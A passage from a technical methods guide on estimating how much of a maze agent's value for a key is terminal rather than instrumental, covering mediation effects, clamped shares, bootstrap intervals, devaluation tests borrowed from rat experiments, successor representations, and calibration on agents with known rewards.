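so the network treats having a key as a small cost. As before, m rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a key is in reach. The readout is 1 without the key and 7 with it. It is −1 with the key and m as if there were none, and 9 without the key and m as if there were one. The total effect is therefore 6, the pure direct effect (PDE) is −2, the pure indirect effect (PIE) is 8 and the interaction (INT) is 0.

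The effects are easy to understand in points but not as percentages. The chest adds 8 points to the key's value and the key's own penalty subtracts 2, so the total effect is 6, the direct share is −33% and the indirect share is 133%. These shares also depend heavily on how much the two effects cancel. If the penalty rose from 2 to 7, the total effect would fall to 1 and the indirect share would rise to 800%, although the chest would still contribute 8 points.

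Statisticians call the indirect effect divided by the total effect the proportion mediated, and they have known about this failure for decades. *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (Sium, Shafee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a programme that discouraged high-school football players from taking steroids. Overall, the programme lowered their intention to use steroids by 0.139, but it also gave them more reasons for using steroids, which by itself raised the intention by 0.042. The proportion mediated is therefore −30%, which can't be read as a share of the total effect.

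Sium and colleagues propose dividing by the sum of the effects' absolute sizes instead. For −2k + 10m this gives 20% direct and 80% indirect. A second number, the degree of suppression, is the fraction of the combined size that cancels out, here 1 − 6/10 = 40%. Both numbers always lie between 0 and 1. But the additive network 2k + 10m also gives 20% direct and 80% indirect, so these shares alone don't distinguish an agent that likes keys from one that dislikes them. They therefore advise reporting the signed effects as well. The signed effects are enough for a key, since its direct value is negative and the agent has no degree of terminality for it.

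### Why clamping hides the problem

Clamping the shares, which means replacing anything below 0% with 0% and anything above 100% with 100%, can give the same result for networks that lead to different behavior. The network −2k + 10m would get the same result as critic A, which values the key only for the sake of the chest. But if the chest disappears, an agent that follows critic A ignores the key, while an agent that follows this network avoids it.

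Clamping also biases averages. If noise gives two mazes direct shares of −10% and 10%, their average is 0%, but after clamping it is 5%. This error is serious because a terminal share of just over 2% can ruin an agent's behaviour, as in the three-state example.

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) clamp their ratios and also count how many were out of range. They studied networks that compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each ratio is the share of the effect of changing the input that disappeared when they froze one layer of the compressing half at its original activations. They call the fraction of out-of-range ratios "Nonlinear Interaction Strength" because they believe a perfectly linear model can't produce such ratios.

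A share can fall out of range without any interaction, because it is calculated from the size of each effect, ignoring its sign. In the linear network −6k + 10m, the total effect has size 2 and the effect that remains after freezing m has size 6, so the share is (2 − 6)/2 = −200%. In −2k + 10m the same calculation gives 67%, which is in range even though the two effects oppose each other. In 2k + 10m + 5km every share is in range, although 28% of the total effect is interaction. The count of out-of-range shares therefore doesn't measure interaction, but the four runs do.

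The layers that Roy and colleagues froze form a single chain, so freezing any one of them blocks the whole effect, and the ratio is always close to 1 however nonlinear the layers are. They found no out-of-range ratios in any of their 75 networks and inferred that the networks behave almost linearly, though they recognise that the chain explains the uniform ratios. The chain also means that clamping did no harm in their data.

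A better approach is to leave the share undefined. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines which steps of an AI agent's run cause its final decision. Mahale had planned to rank steps by their mediated share, but found that a step with a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of 0.40 scores 133%, which would place it above a step whose influence is entirely mediated. Under the amended rule, researchers report no share if the direct effect differs in sign from the total effect or exceeds it, and they must report how many cases they excluded. The statistics package *manymome* likewise computes the proportion mediated only if all the effects have the same sign.

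For a key, the rule should cover every part of the total effect. For example, the earlier network 4k + 10m − 5km passes Mahale's test even though its interaction is negative.

### Average the effects before dividing

A study covers many situations, and there are two ways to combine them. Take two mazes:

| Maze | TE | PDE | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |

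The mean of the two shares is 50%. Averaging the effects before dividing gives 1.2/5.25, or 23%. Averaging the shares counts both mazes equally, although the key hardly matters to the agent in the second. Averaging the effects weights each maze by its total effect, so it measures how much of the key's value over all these mazes is direct, which is more useful. It is also more stable. If the second maze's PDE were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the mean of the shares would rise by 10 percentage points and the ratio of the means by only 1.

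The ratio of the means should therefore be the main result. It can hide a real pattern, such as a high direct share in mazes where the chest is far away, so one should also plot each maze's share.

The two methods can differ widely in real data. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports a proportion mediated of 38.1% for one liver enzyme, based on ratios calculated separately for many simulated draws. Dividing the estimated indirect effect (−0.0033) by the estimated total effect (−0.0019) gives about 174%. Neither figure means much when the total effect is this close to zero, and the reported 95% interval runs from −65.6% to 77.1%.

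### Set a minimum total effect in advance

The researcher should not compute a separate share for a maze with a very small total effect, and should set the minimum total effect before seeing any shares. Excluding the second maze above changes the mean share from 50% to 20%, so someone who sets the minimum afterwards can choose between the two means.

We can set a reasonable minimum for the total effect from the control pairs, in which the key only moves between two equally distant spots. If the largest effect in these pairs is 0.1 points, we can require a total effect of at least 1 point. An error of 0.1 in the PDE then shifts a maze's share by at most 10 percentage points. If the readout is a count of moves, we should use one set of runs to select the mazes and another to measure the effects, because some of the selected mazes will have high counts partly by chance.

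Excluding mazes because their PDE is negative would raise the average PDE and make the key look more terminal. Mahale needs a share for every step to rank the steps, but we can compute the ratio of the means without a share for every maze. We can therefore keep the mazes with a negative PDE, apply the sign rule to the averaged effects, and report how many such mazes there are.

The key can have influence even when its total effect is small. In −8k + 10m, a direct effect of −8 cancels an indirect effect of 8, so the total effect is 0. In Mahale's example with a planted chain of steps, a decisive step had a total effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten, although its direct effect in those runs was about 0.25. *Total-effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-called "Full" or "Complete" Mediation* (2023) describes a case in which two opposing paths were about 118,000% and −119,000% of a tiny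 total effect.

*Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* advises researchers who find no evidence of a total effect to consider whether to continue, partly because of the risk of false positives. That advice is sensible for noisy data on people, but in a network with a deterministic readout the effects in each maze are exact, so they are worth measuring in the excluded mazes too and reporting in points.

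### "Purely instrumental" needs an upper limit

Researchers who study people often distinguish full mediation, where a cause works only through the mediator, from partial mediation. They often claim full mediation when the direct effect is not statistically significant. The conclusion then depends on the sample size, because a small study can miss a large direct effect and a very large study will detect a trivial one.

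The same mistake is possible with keys. Suppose the residual share is 3% with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −5% to 11%, so the result is not significant, but that doesn't justify calling the agent's interest in keys purely instrumental. With 16 times as many mazes and the same estimate, the interval would be about 1% to 5%, and the key would have a significant terminal share even though the agent hadn't changed. It is better to report the upper limit and say that the terminal share is probably below 11% in the first case, or below 5% in the second.

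An average direct effect of zero can also result when the key has positive direct value in some mazes and negative direct value in others. A zero direct effect does not rule out interaction either, and most of the 174 studies reviewed in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues, 2021) did not check for it.

### Uncertainty from the choice of situations

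Effects differ from maze to maze, even when each is calculated exactly. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact indirect effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small for each prompt, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If a key's effects vary as much, averaging over 100 mazes gives a standard error of 5% of the mean effect. With common fast approximations to patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision would take at least four times as many mazes.

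The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for the share. We draw as many mazes as we have, at random with replacement, and calculate the ratio of the means. We repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each maze must stay together with its mirror image and all its patched runs.

Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, tested this percentile method on simulated data. They prefer it to a bias-corrected version, which too often detected effects that didn't exist. They also found that the proportion mediated can remain biased even with 1,000 observations if the direct effect is small or zero, and that more data does not always narrow its interval. Their sample sizes don't apply to networks, because the simulations estimate effects from noisy data, but the ratio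 can still be unstable, which is another reason to report intervals for the effects themselves.

### Uncertainty from the choice of mediator

A different set of mazes might also have led the researcher to a different representation of the chest. Méloux and colleagues tested whether changing the data similarly changes which circuit is found. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the sentences about Mary and John, the comparison of years, and verb agreement. They repeated the whole search on 100 resamples of each dataset and measured the overlap between every two circuits as before. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts.

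| What changed | Mean overlap, as reported | Mean overlap, same five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

They did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, so the last column averages only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover. Surprisingly, resampling changes the circuits more than new data does. One reason may be that a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of them, so it contains less information.

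Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Only the circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small met this threshold, with a mean overlap of 1.00, and it usually consisted of a single connection.

These figures concern which components a search selects when it tries to locate a representation of the chest. Two different sets of channels can carry the same information and give the same residual share. The right test is therefore to repeat the search on resampled mazes and recalculate the share each time.

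Resampling doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the researcher's own decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the type of ablation, the metric and the size threshold, using only options from published work. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42), but they still differed considerably, and the paper does not attribute this to random seeds. The report should list the share for each acceptable mediator and baseline, because an interval based on a single choice would be too narrow.

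### Uncertainty from training

Neither of these studies retrained the models. A researcher doesn't need to retrain to make a claim about one agent, but does need to for a claim about what a training method produces, because each trained agent counts as a single observation, however many mazes it runs through.

Roy and colleagues trained three networks per configuration and acknowledge that this gives imprecise standard deviations. If three agents have an average residual share of 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the training method's average is 8% to 32%. Ten agents with the same average and spread would narrow it to 16% to 24%.

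### A worked record

The following record shows what to report. The agent and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | One network trained on key-and-chest mazes, including some with a key and no chest |
| Readout | The critic's output in points of reward, named in advance as the main readout |
| Situations | 200 matched pairs with the key in an open or a sealed room, each averaged with its mirror image |
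| Exclusions | 12 pairs with a total effect below 1 point, a minimum set in advance |
| Opposite signs | 7 of the remaining 188 pairs had a negative PDE and stayed in the averages |
| Represented end | Nine channels in one layer and a direction in a later layer, both of which passed the redirection tests |
| Joint patching | Both overwritten in the same run |
| Search for missed copies | In mazes without a key, the chest changes the readout by 7.9 points before patching and 0.2 after |
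| Baselines | A missing chest (main) and a walled-in chest, both with natural-looking activations |

The record should give the result of the check on activations separately for each kind of run, because an average can hide implausible runs. Mahale gives the example of a later step that copies an earlier one 90% of the time. Holding the later step fixed is plausible in 90% of cases if the earlier step stays the same, but in only 10% if it changes. The average is 50% however reliable the copying is. For a key, the run that may be implausible is the one where the key is reachable but the chest is absent.

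The average readouts over the 188 pairs are:

| State of the represented end | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| As in the run with the key | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| As in the run without the key | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Missing chest | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Walled-in chest | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The effects follow by subtraction, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets:

| Effect | Points | Share of TE |
|---|---|---|
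| TE | 10.0 (9.3 to 10.7) | 100% |
| PDE | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.5) | 22% (19% to 25%) |
| PIE | 6.5 (6.0 to 7.0) | 65% (62% to 68%) |
| INT | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 13% (10% to 16%) |
| Controlled direct effect, missing chest | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1) | 18% (15% to 21%) |
| Controlled direct effect, walled-in chest | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) | 20% (17% to 23%) |

All the parts are positive, so the shares can count as degrees of terminality. The residual share is 18% with the main baseline. The direct share is 22% if the interaction counts as indirect and 35% if it counts as direct.

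The record should also include the results that could weaken the main one. Patching only the first copy would have given a residual share of 41%. The 0.2 points left over in the search for missed copies are about 2.5% of the chest's effect, so another copy could account for roughly 2 of the 18 percentage points. Another representation that passed the tests gives 23%, and the action scores give 26%. Four more agents trained the same way have residual shares of 11%, 16%, 23% and 27%.

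These results support this statement: "In mazes where a reachable key raised this agent's critic output by at least 1 point, about 18% of the rise remained when we set the represented chest to absent (95% interval 15% to 21%). The figure was 20% with the other baseline and 23% with the other representation."

These results do not justify saying that the agent wants keys for their own sake, because the remaining 18% may have other explanations. For the training method, the average across the five agents is 19%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 27%.

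## Find out what a remaining direct effect means

In the worked record, 18% of the key's value remained after the researcher set the represented chest to absent. That the network values the key for itself is only one of four main explanations for a remainder like this.

| Explanation | Example | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher missed part of the represented end | A second copy of the chest is still active | The key's effect is smaller in mazes that really have no chest |
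| The key serves another end | Keys also open doors to gems | The remainder disappears when the gems are gone too |
| The network learned the key's value from the chest and stored it | The critic's weights give any key 4 points | The remainder survives without any end, but fades if the agent trains on keys that lead to nothing |
| The network values the key for itself | Training paid 4 points per key | The remainder survives without any end, and lasts through that training as long as keys still pay |

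The search for missed copies deals with the first explanation. Testing the second means listing everything a key can do in the environment and removing those uses one at a time. Suppose the readout is 10m + 2d, where d is the represented chance of opening a door to a gem, and a key raises d from 0 to 1. Setting m to absent leaves 2 points of the key's value, and setting d to absent as well leaves nothing. This is feasible in a maze with a few kinds of object, but the list will never be complete for a language model, which has read about keys in thousands of settings.

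It is much harder to tell a stored value from one the network places on the key for its own sake, because neither depends on what the network currently represents about the chest.

### How the chest's reward becomes a stored value for the key

Critics usually learn by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each situation towards the estimate for the next one. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives the standard equations. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the error in the critic's estimate is

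δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is the discount factor, usually slightly below 1. In the simplest case, the algorithm then adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate.

The agent passes through three successive states: in the corridor, holding the key, and standing at the chest with the key. Opening the chest gives 10 points and ends the run, and nothing else gives points. α is 0.5, γ is 1, and all the estimates start at 0.

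| After run | Corridor | Holding the key | At the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Many | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the first run, only the last estimate changes, because only the last move is rewarded. On the second run, holding the key leads to a state that now has a value of 5, so the key's estimate rises by half of that. The chest's reward moves back one state per run until the key has the same value as the chest.

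In this example, the key's 10 points are stored in a table, and looking them up does not involve the chest. If the chest stopped giving points, the next run would change only the estimate for the chest. The key's entry would stay at 10 after that run, then fall to 7.5, 5 and 3.1 over the following three.

A neural network computes its estimate from the whole observation, so it can account for whether there is a chest. Whether it learns to do so depends on the training mazes. If a critic is a weighted sum of inputs, the algorithm adds αδ times each input to that input's weight. Suppose the inputs K (the agent holds a key) and E (the chest is attainable) from the first toy case are always 1 at the same time, and 10 points follow. Every update then adds the same amount to both weights. If both weights start at 0, they end at 5, and half of the key's value is direct. If they start at −1 for K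 and 1 for E, they end at 4 and 6, the weights of critic C.

So critic C can result from training that never gave any reward for a key. Random starting weights alone can also give two agents different shares. Adding mazes with a key and no chest to the training solves this problem. In those mazes K is 1, E is 0 and no reward follows, so training on both kinds of maze moves K's weight to 0 and E's to 10.

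There are also reasons to expect stored values in larger networks. Garriga-Alonso suggests in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, that networks express fairly short-term goals more efficiently as cached skills than as plans they evaluate. Rigoli (2025) makes a similar suggestion about brains in *On the origin of the reward function*. Planning every step to a distant reward takes too much computation, and pursuing something that usually leads there takes less. Both suggestions are conjectures, but they fit how temporal-difference learning works.

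### What the critic does when the agent picks up the key

One test needs no further training. If a critic has finished learning, δ is about zero on familiar moves, so

r = V(s) − γV(s′).

The right-hand side is the reward the critic implies for a move, and we can calculate it for the move that picks up the key.

Suppose two agents are each in a maze with a reachable key and no chest, and both critics output 4. If the first agent received 4 points per key in training, its critic's output should drop to about 0 when the agent picks up the key, because a critic estimates only future reward. If the second agent's 4 points came from the chest, its critic's output should stay near 4, because in training the chest's reward came after the agent picked up the key.

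The test cannot rule out a direct reward for holding the key. If the agent received 0.04 points for every step on which it held one, the critic's value would also stay at 4, since with γ at 0.99 an endless stream of such rewards is worth 0.04/0.01 = 4. Someone who knows the training reward can rule this out. The test also applies only to critics, because action scores have no such relation between one step and the next.

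### Devaluing the end in rats and in networks

Psychologists have long had the same problem with rats that press levers for food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then made one group averse to the lever's food and a control group averse to the other food. In a test without food, the first group pressed less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

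The rats' pressing therefore depended partly on how much they currently valued the food. The test had to leave out food, because otherwise the rats could have learned from the bad taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The control group shows that the drop did not come from illness or from food aversions in general.

We can do the same with a network:

1. Make two copies of the agent.
2. Train one copy briefly next to a chest that opens without a key and pays nothing, with no keys in the maze. Train the other copy in the same way with a different object that used to pay, such as a coin.
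3. Check that the critic's output has fallen about equally for the chest and the coin.
4. Freeze the weights and measure the key's effect in ordinary mazes.

Devaluation does not require finding the represented end, so it checks the patching result independently. If patching leaves 18% of the key's value and devaluation leaves 5%, the patch probably missed something. But training on chests can also alter the weights that respond to keys, which weakens the test. The coin copy shows how much a general disturbance matters, but not whether the network confuses chests with keys in particular.

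The result may depend on how long the agent has trained. López, Soto and Bura (2016) summarise the common view that, with enough training, pressing becomes a habit that devaluation does not affect, though they also cite a study that disagrees. But in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training on the final schedule, but not after 2 or 16 days. Each group had only 10 or 11 rats, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Copies of a network are easy to save during training, and one should measure the residual share in several of them before describing it as typical of the training method.

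### A subgoal can be slow to respond

A key is an early step in a sequence, and early steps can look independent of the end when they are not. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half of the rats then received an injection that made them ill, straight after drinking the solution. The others received it six hours after drinking, too late to produce an aversion. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight after drinking performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

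The first action did depend on the value of the sugar, but only after the rats had experienced that value for themselves. In another experiment, Balleine and colleagues let some of the rats taste the sugar again before the test, and these rats performed the first action less, even though they had not practised the sequence again. The earlier result therefore does not show that the first action had acquired a value of its own.

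For an agent with memory, the equivalent is to let it open a worthless chest early in an episode and then measure the key's value. If the key loses its remaining value, that value was instrumental, and the original patch had not affected the part of the network that controls decisions about keys. For an agent without memory, the brief training on worthless chests has to be used instead.

### Cues that rats work for

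Sometimes the value does survive. In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005), as Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first learned that a cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water aversive by pairing it with illness. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it.

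*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reports the same result with flavoured pellets. Rats worked more for the food cue than for a control cue (p = 0.043), and making the pellets aversive had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that the effect was zero, because there were only 11 rats in two groups. A further 12 rats also showed no effect of devaluation, which strengthens the evidence, but a moderate loss of value could still have gone undetected.

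Burke and colleagues also made a cue whose value was purely instrumental. They taught rats that one light meant one flavour and another light meant a second flavour that the rats liked equally. They then added a sound to the second light and delivered the first flavour. The light already predicted something equally good, so all the rats could learn from the sound was which flavour was coming. Five rats trained this way worked to hear the sound. In a related experiment by the same group, making the food aversive eliminated responding for such a cue.

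The same behaviour can therefore have either basis, and an ordinary cue probably combines both, as critic C does. Parkinson and colleagues' result shows that the cue's value did not depend on that particular food. Rigoli's conclusion that the cue had become valuable in itself, and not as a means to food, is too strong. Burke and colleagues describe what remains as a general affective state, which could be an expectation that something good is coming. A network could similarly have activations that signal "reward is near" without specifying a chest. A key that raises these activations would keep its value after we remove the chest, but that value would still depend on an expectation of later reward.

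One can adapt the lever test to a maze agent by adding a switch that makes a key appear, in a maze with no chest and no reward. The agent has never seen the switch, so it has no habit of pressing it. If the critic outputs 0 before the key appears and 4 afterwards, δ is about 4, and brief further training will make pressing more likely. An agent that approaches visible keys only by habit, with no rise in the critic's output, will not learn to press the switch. The test therefore separates habit from value, but it cannot distinguish a stored value from a value for the key itself.

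Values learned indirectly, through another signal or subgoal, may depend even less on the end. Rigoli describes experiments in which a light signalled food and a tone then signalled the light. After the experimenters devalued the food, animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. If networks behave the same way, a map that leads to a key could have a higher residual share than the key. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to check.

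### Changing the reward and changing the route

A network can also store something between a complete value and a full plan. The successor representation is a table M that records, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′),

summed over all the states s′ that may follow. *Reward Bases* points out that if the reward r changes, an agent with a stored M can recalculate every value immediately. If the routes between states change, however, M is out of date and the agent has to relearn it.

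Suppose that in the additive network, picking up a key is worth 2 and opening the chest is worth 10. With a key in reach, the agent picks up one key and opens 0.9 chests on average, so the value is 1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Without the key, it opens 0.1 chests on average, so the value is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The key's effect is the difference, 10. The next table shows this effect after something changes at the chest but before the agent has met another key.

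| What the agent has learned | The chest stops paying | Keys stop opening chests |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the maze, used for planning | 2 | 2 |
| The table M and the rewards | 2 | 10 |
| Only the total values | 10 | 10 |

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this contrast to study people. Participants learned two sequences of states, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then went through only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the routes swapped, and said which starting point they preferred. Participants adjusted their preferences in both cases, but more when the rewards had changed. This suggests that people combine planning with a stored map, since people who relied only on stored totals would not have adjusted in either case.

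To test a network, we train one copy from positions at the chest, with the key already in hand, where the chest opens but gives no reward. We train a second copy from the same positions, where the chest gives the same reward as before but a lever opens it instead of a key. We then freeze both copies and measure the effect of a key in mazes where the agent starts without one. If the effect falls in the first copy and stays high in the second, the agent still values the key for the sake of the chest, because it falsely believes that keys still open it. Someone who ran only the second test could easily mistake this false belief for terminal value.

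### Is a stored value already terminal?

If the tests rule out missed copies and other ends, and the remainder is a stored value, there is a good case for calling that value terminal. It doesn't depend on the represented end, and this method defines the degree of terminality by that independence. It can motivate new behaviour, such as pressing the switch. If nobody trains the network any further, the network will pursue keys for as long as it runs, whether or not there are chests. How the value arose doesn't change this, just as people who came to enjoy cooking because it pleased their family may still enjoy it when they live alone.

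The argument against this is that a critic's stored value estimates reward, and an estimate based on chests is wrong when there are none. We would not normally say that someone who walks to a shop that turns out to be closed wants to visit closed shops. Further training would correct the estimate, which suggests that the value still depends on the chest, but through training rather than through the activations.

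But training can erase any value. If chests stopped paying, the value of the chest would disappear too, and the chest is the clearest example of an end in these mazes. What matters is which reward sustains the value. To find out, we can continue training a copy of the agent with the original reward function and add mazes that contain a key and no chest. Return to the critic that computes 5K + 5E, and see where its weights settle:

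| Reward in the continued training | Weight of K | Weight of E |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for the chest, nothing for the key | 0 | 10 |
| 10 for the chest, 2 for the key | 2 | 10 |

In the first row, the direct effect disappears because it was a stored value. In the second, 2 points remain because keys still give reward. This is better than withdrawing the chest's reward, which would also remove the agent's reason to move around the maze competently.

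The retraining test needs some precautions:

- A second copy should train for just as long on the original mazes, to show how much the share drifts anyway.
- The agent must keep meeting keys. If it starts to avoid them, their value stops changing, and the stored part may seem permanent.
- The share should level off before the researcher reads it. In the temporal-difference example, a stored value of 10 is still at 3.1 after the fourth run without a reward.
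- The final measurement should include mazes that look different from those used in the retraining.

The last precaution comes from research on animal learning. Rigoli notes that a response to a food cue can disappear in one experimental chamber and return in another, so the animal had learned not to respond in a particular place but hadn't lost the association. It isn't known whether a cue that animals work for regains its value in this way, but a network could learn that keys are worthless in mazes with grey walls and still pursue them in mazes with brown ones.

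Retraining also can't show a network's history. Two networks with identical weights respond identically to the same retraining, even if only one of them was ever rewarded for keys. The test shows which rewards would sustain the value from now on.

It is reasonable to count a stored value as terminal for a network whose weights will stay fixed, as long as the report says that the value is stored. For an agent that will keep learning, the report should also say how quickly the value faded in retraining, because a remaining direct effect that disappears after a thousand steps is much less concerning than one that lasts for ten million.

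### Calibrate the method on agents with known rewards

Before trusting the method on an agent whose values are unknown, one should try it on agents whose values are approximately known. The natural choice is a set of key-and-chest agents that differ only in how much training pays for a key. If the chest pays 10 and a reachable key raises the chance of opening it by 0.8, the key's instrumental value is 8 and the expected residual share is b/(b + 8), where b is the reward per key:

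| Reward per key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected residual share | 0% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

The 0.8 will vary between agents, because an agent rewarded for keys may spend its time collecting them and open fewer chests. One should therefore calculate each agent's expected share from its own runs. The key should be within reach but not yet collected, since the critic's estimate no longer includes a key's reward once the agent has received it.

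The measured share should rise with b, but it would also rise if the method always added 15 percentage points. The agents with b = 0 show how large this kind of error is. If their average share is 12%, a share of 18% for another agent is weak evidence that it values keys for their own sake. The person searching for the represented end should not know which agent got which reward, because they may be tempted to stop when the share looks right.

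However, **the value an agent learns for a key may not match the reward it received for one in training**. If keys and chests always occur together and the weights start at 0, the weighted-sum critic divides the reward equally between K and E whether training gives 0 or 8 points for a key. The direct share is then 50% in every agent, and even a perfectly accurate method would appear to fail the calibration.

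Suppose that training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can then accept a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal if the mazes in which the two goals call for different behaviour make up no more than a fraction ε of training. Their agents stopped over-collecting keys only when such mazes made up about 10% of training, so calibration agents should have considerably more. A cautious choice would be a third of mazes with keys but no chests, and a third with chests that open without keys. The environment suits this because it represents each maze as a simple 15 × 15 grid.

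We should also check separately what each agent learned. If the training mazes also contain coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, we can place a key and a coin equally far from the agent in a maze without a chest and give it time to reach only one of them. An agent that learned a value of 2 for keys should choose the key over the 1-point coin, but the 4-point coin over the key. If an agent trained with b = 2 ignores keys in this test, we should not count it as an example of a 20% share.

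Calibration agents can cover the other explanations too. Some could have keys that also open doors to gems, so the correct explanation is "another end". Others could train only on mazes where every key leads to a chest, which should produce stored values. A researcher who cannot tell these groups apart has no basis for interpreting a remaining direct effect in an unfamiliar agent.

### Why compiled networks are too easy

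A network built with known values, instead of trained, may be unrealistic. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (Garriga-Alonso, 2023) describes making toy models that contain a known reward and checking whether interpretability probes can find it. It was very easy to see how the first of these models planned, and Garriga-Alonso came to regard them as unrealistic.

Networks compiled from programs have the same problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negligible interaction in 99 of 129 Tracr programs, which follows from how the compiler works. Tracr stores each variable in a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the two inputs, as when it compares two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction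 was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect.

In a compiled network, removing a component and restoring it therefore usually give the same result, so a researcher who confuses the two will not notice the mistake. Because the network stores the chest and the key separately, a patch to the chest cannot accidentally change the key. The network also has no values left over from an earlier reward, because its weights did not come from training.

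Compiled networks are still useful for finding bugs in the software. If someone compiles the formula 2k + 10m and the software reports a direct share other than 20% for the usual four runs, the software has a bug.
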